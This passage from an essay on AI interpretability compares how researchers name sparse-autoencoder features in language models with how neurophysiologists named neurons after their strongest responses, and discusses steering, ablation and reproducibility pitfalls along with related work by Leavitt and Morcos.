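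Curved concepts cause another problem. The days of the week form a loop, so imagine them evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding one unit of Thursday to a sentence about Monday gives

(1, 0) + (−0.90, 0.43) = (0.10, 0.43)

No day lies at this point, which is less than halfway out from the centre, in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. Someone who saw the model become confused might conclude that the feature had nothing to do with Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the activations from the average position for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. They suggest that this explains why steering single features is often unreliable.

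Testing a feature by switching it off can also mislead. Feature 6510 is inactive on "short", so setting it to zero there changes nothing. A researcher who tried only that word would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature for spelling.

### The argument from neuroscience

The comparison with physiology supports an argument for doubting the names of AI features:

1. Physiologists named neurons after the strongest responses in a chosen set of stimuli.
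2. Many of those names predicted responses to other stimuli poorly.
3. AI researchers name features after the strongest activations in a chosen body of text.
4. So the names of AI features will probably also predict activations on other inputs poorly.

The first three statements are largely true, although the third now describes only the first step of the better studies. Whether the conclusion follows depends on why the physiologists' names failed. One reason was that they could infer little about the rest of a tuning curve from its peak. This limit is logical, so it applies to any system with graded responses. Neuron 221 shows the same failure in a language model.

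Physiologists missed quiet neurons, and Tian and colleagues similarly had to leave out rarely active features, because both kinds of study need enough responses to work with.

Other reasons for the physiologists' failures don't apply to AI models. Hubel and Wiesel had time to show each cell only a few shapes, whereas an AI researcher can run a model on any input and record every feature at once, without noise. This makes a bad name much easier to discover, but researchers still can't test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of ten tokens. Researchers have to choose which to try, and the passages that matter most for safety may be rare or not yet written.

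Researchers also know every weight in an artificial network. Cammarata and colleagues used the weights to show that their neuron responded to the curves in pictures of clocks, whereas Hubel and Wiesel, recording from cats, had to guess at the wiring. Knowing the weights helps less in the later layers of a large model, where a feature depends on many earlier features that researchers must also name.

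The biggest difference between studying AI features and studying neurons is probably that researchers can alter any feature. In the study of "short", researchers removed one component of one feature and changed nothing else. No drug or electric current can alter a monkey's brain nearly that precisely.

These advantages weaken the argument when researchers have tested a name in these ways, but the argument still applies fully to the millions of names that a language model has written after reading a few passages.

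The physiologists' detectors are more reproducible than the autoencoder's features. Convexity detectors appear in frog after frog, and their fibres always end in the same layer of the tectum. When researchers trained the Llama autoencoder again on the same model, most of the original features had no close counterpart.

### Researchers who have compared the two fields

The two fields share an idea as well as an analogy. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field, who later criticized V1 research, showed that a system trained to describe natural images using only a few active elements at a time develops receptive fields like those of simple cells. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a model's activations.

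Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, traced the habit of studying single units to Hubel and Wiesel and to Barlow, and noted that neuroscientists were moving on to whole populations of neurons. To test whether a network needs selective neurons at all, they trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that discouraged class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond differently to different categories of picture. Deleting a neuron from a trained network can't answer this question, because the rest of the network has learned to rely on it.

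The networks didn't need class selectivity, and in some cases did better with less of it. In a second paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos suggested that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand how a network works.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can classify pictures without neurons devoted to particular classes. It is weaker evidence against naming the selective neurons a network does have, since a network may use neurons it could have done without. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. A curve detector responds to cups, wheels and clocks, so it could have low class selectivity even if its name is accurate.

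Later researchers accepted the complaint about single neurons but not the conclusion that selectivity is a distraction. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) matches the mixed neurons of AI models with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, and contrasts both with the grandmother cell. It suggests that neuroscientists might benefit from sparse autoencoders, which look for selective directions where single neurons are mixed. Longon and colleagues tried something similar when they used an image network's activity to predict human brain scans. Their predictions improved when they used sparse features instead of the network's neurons.

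*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies automatic descriptions to neurons in the monkey's visual cortex, from V1 to a later area called V4. It points out that small stimulus sets can also keep researchers from finding a good name, because a neuron that seems unselective may prove clearly selective when tested with a wider range of images. Gross's team nearly missed the selectivity of their hand cell in this way.
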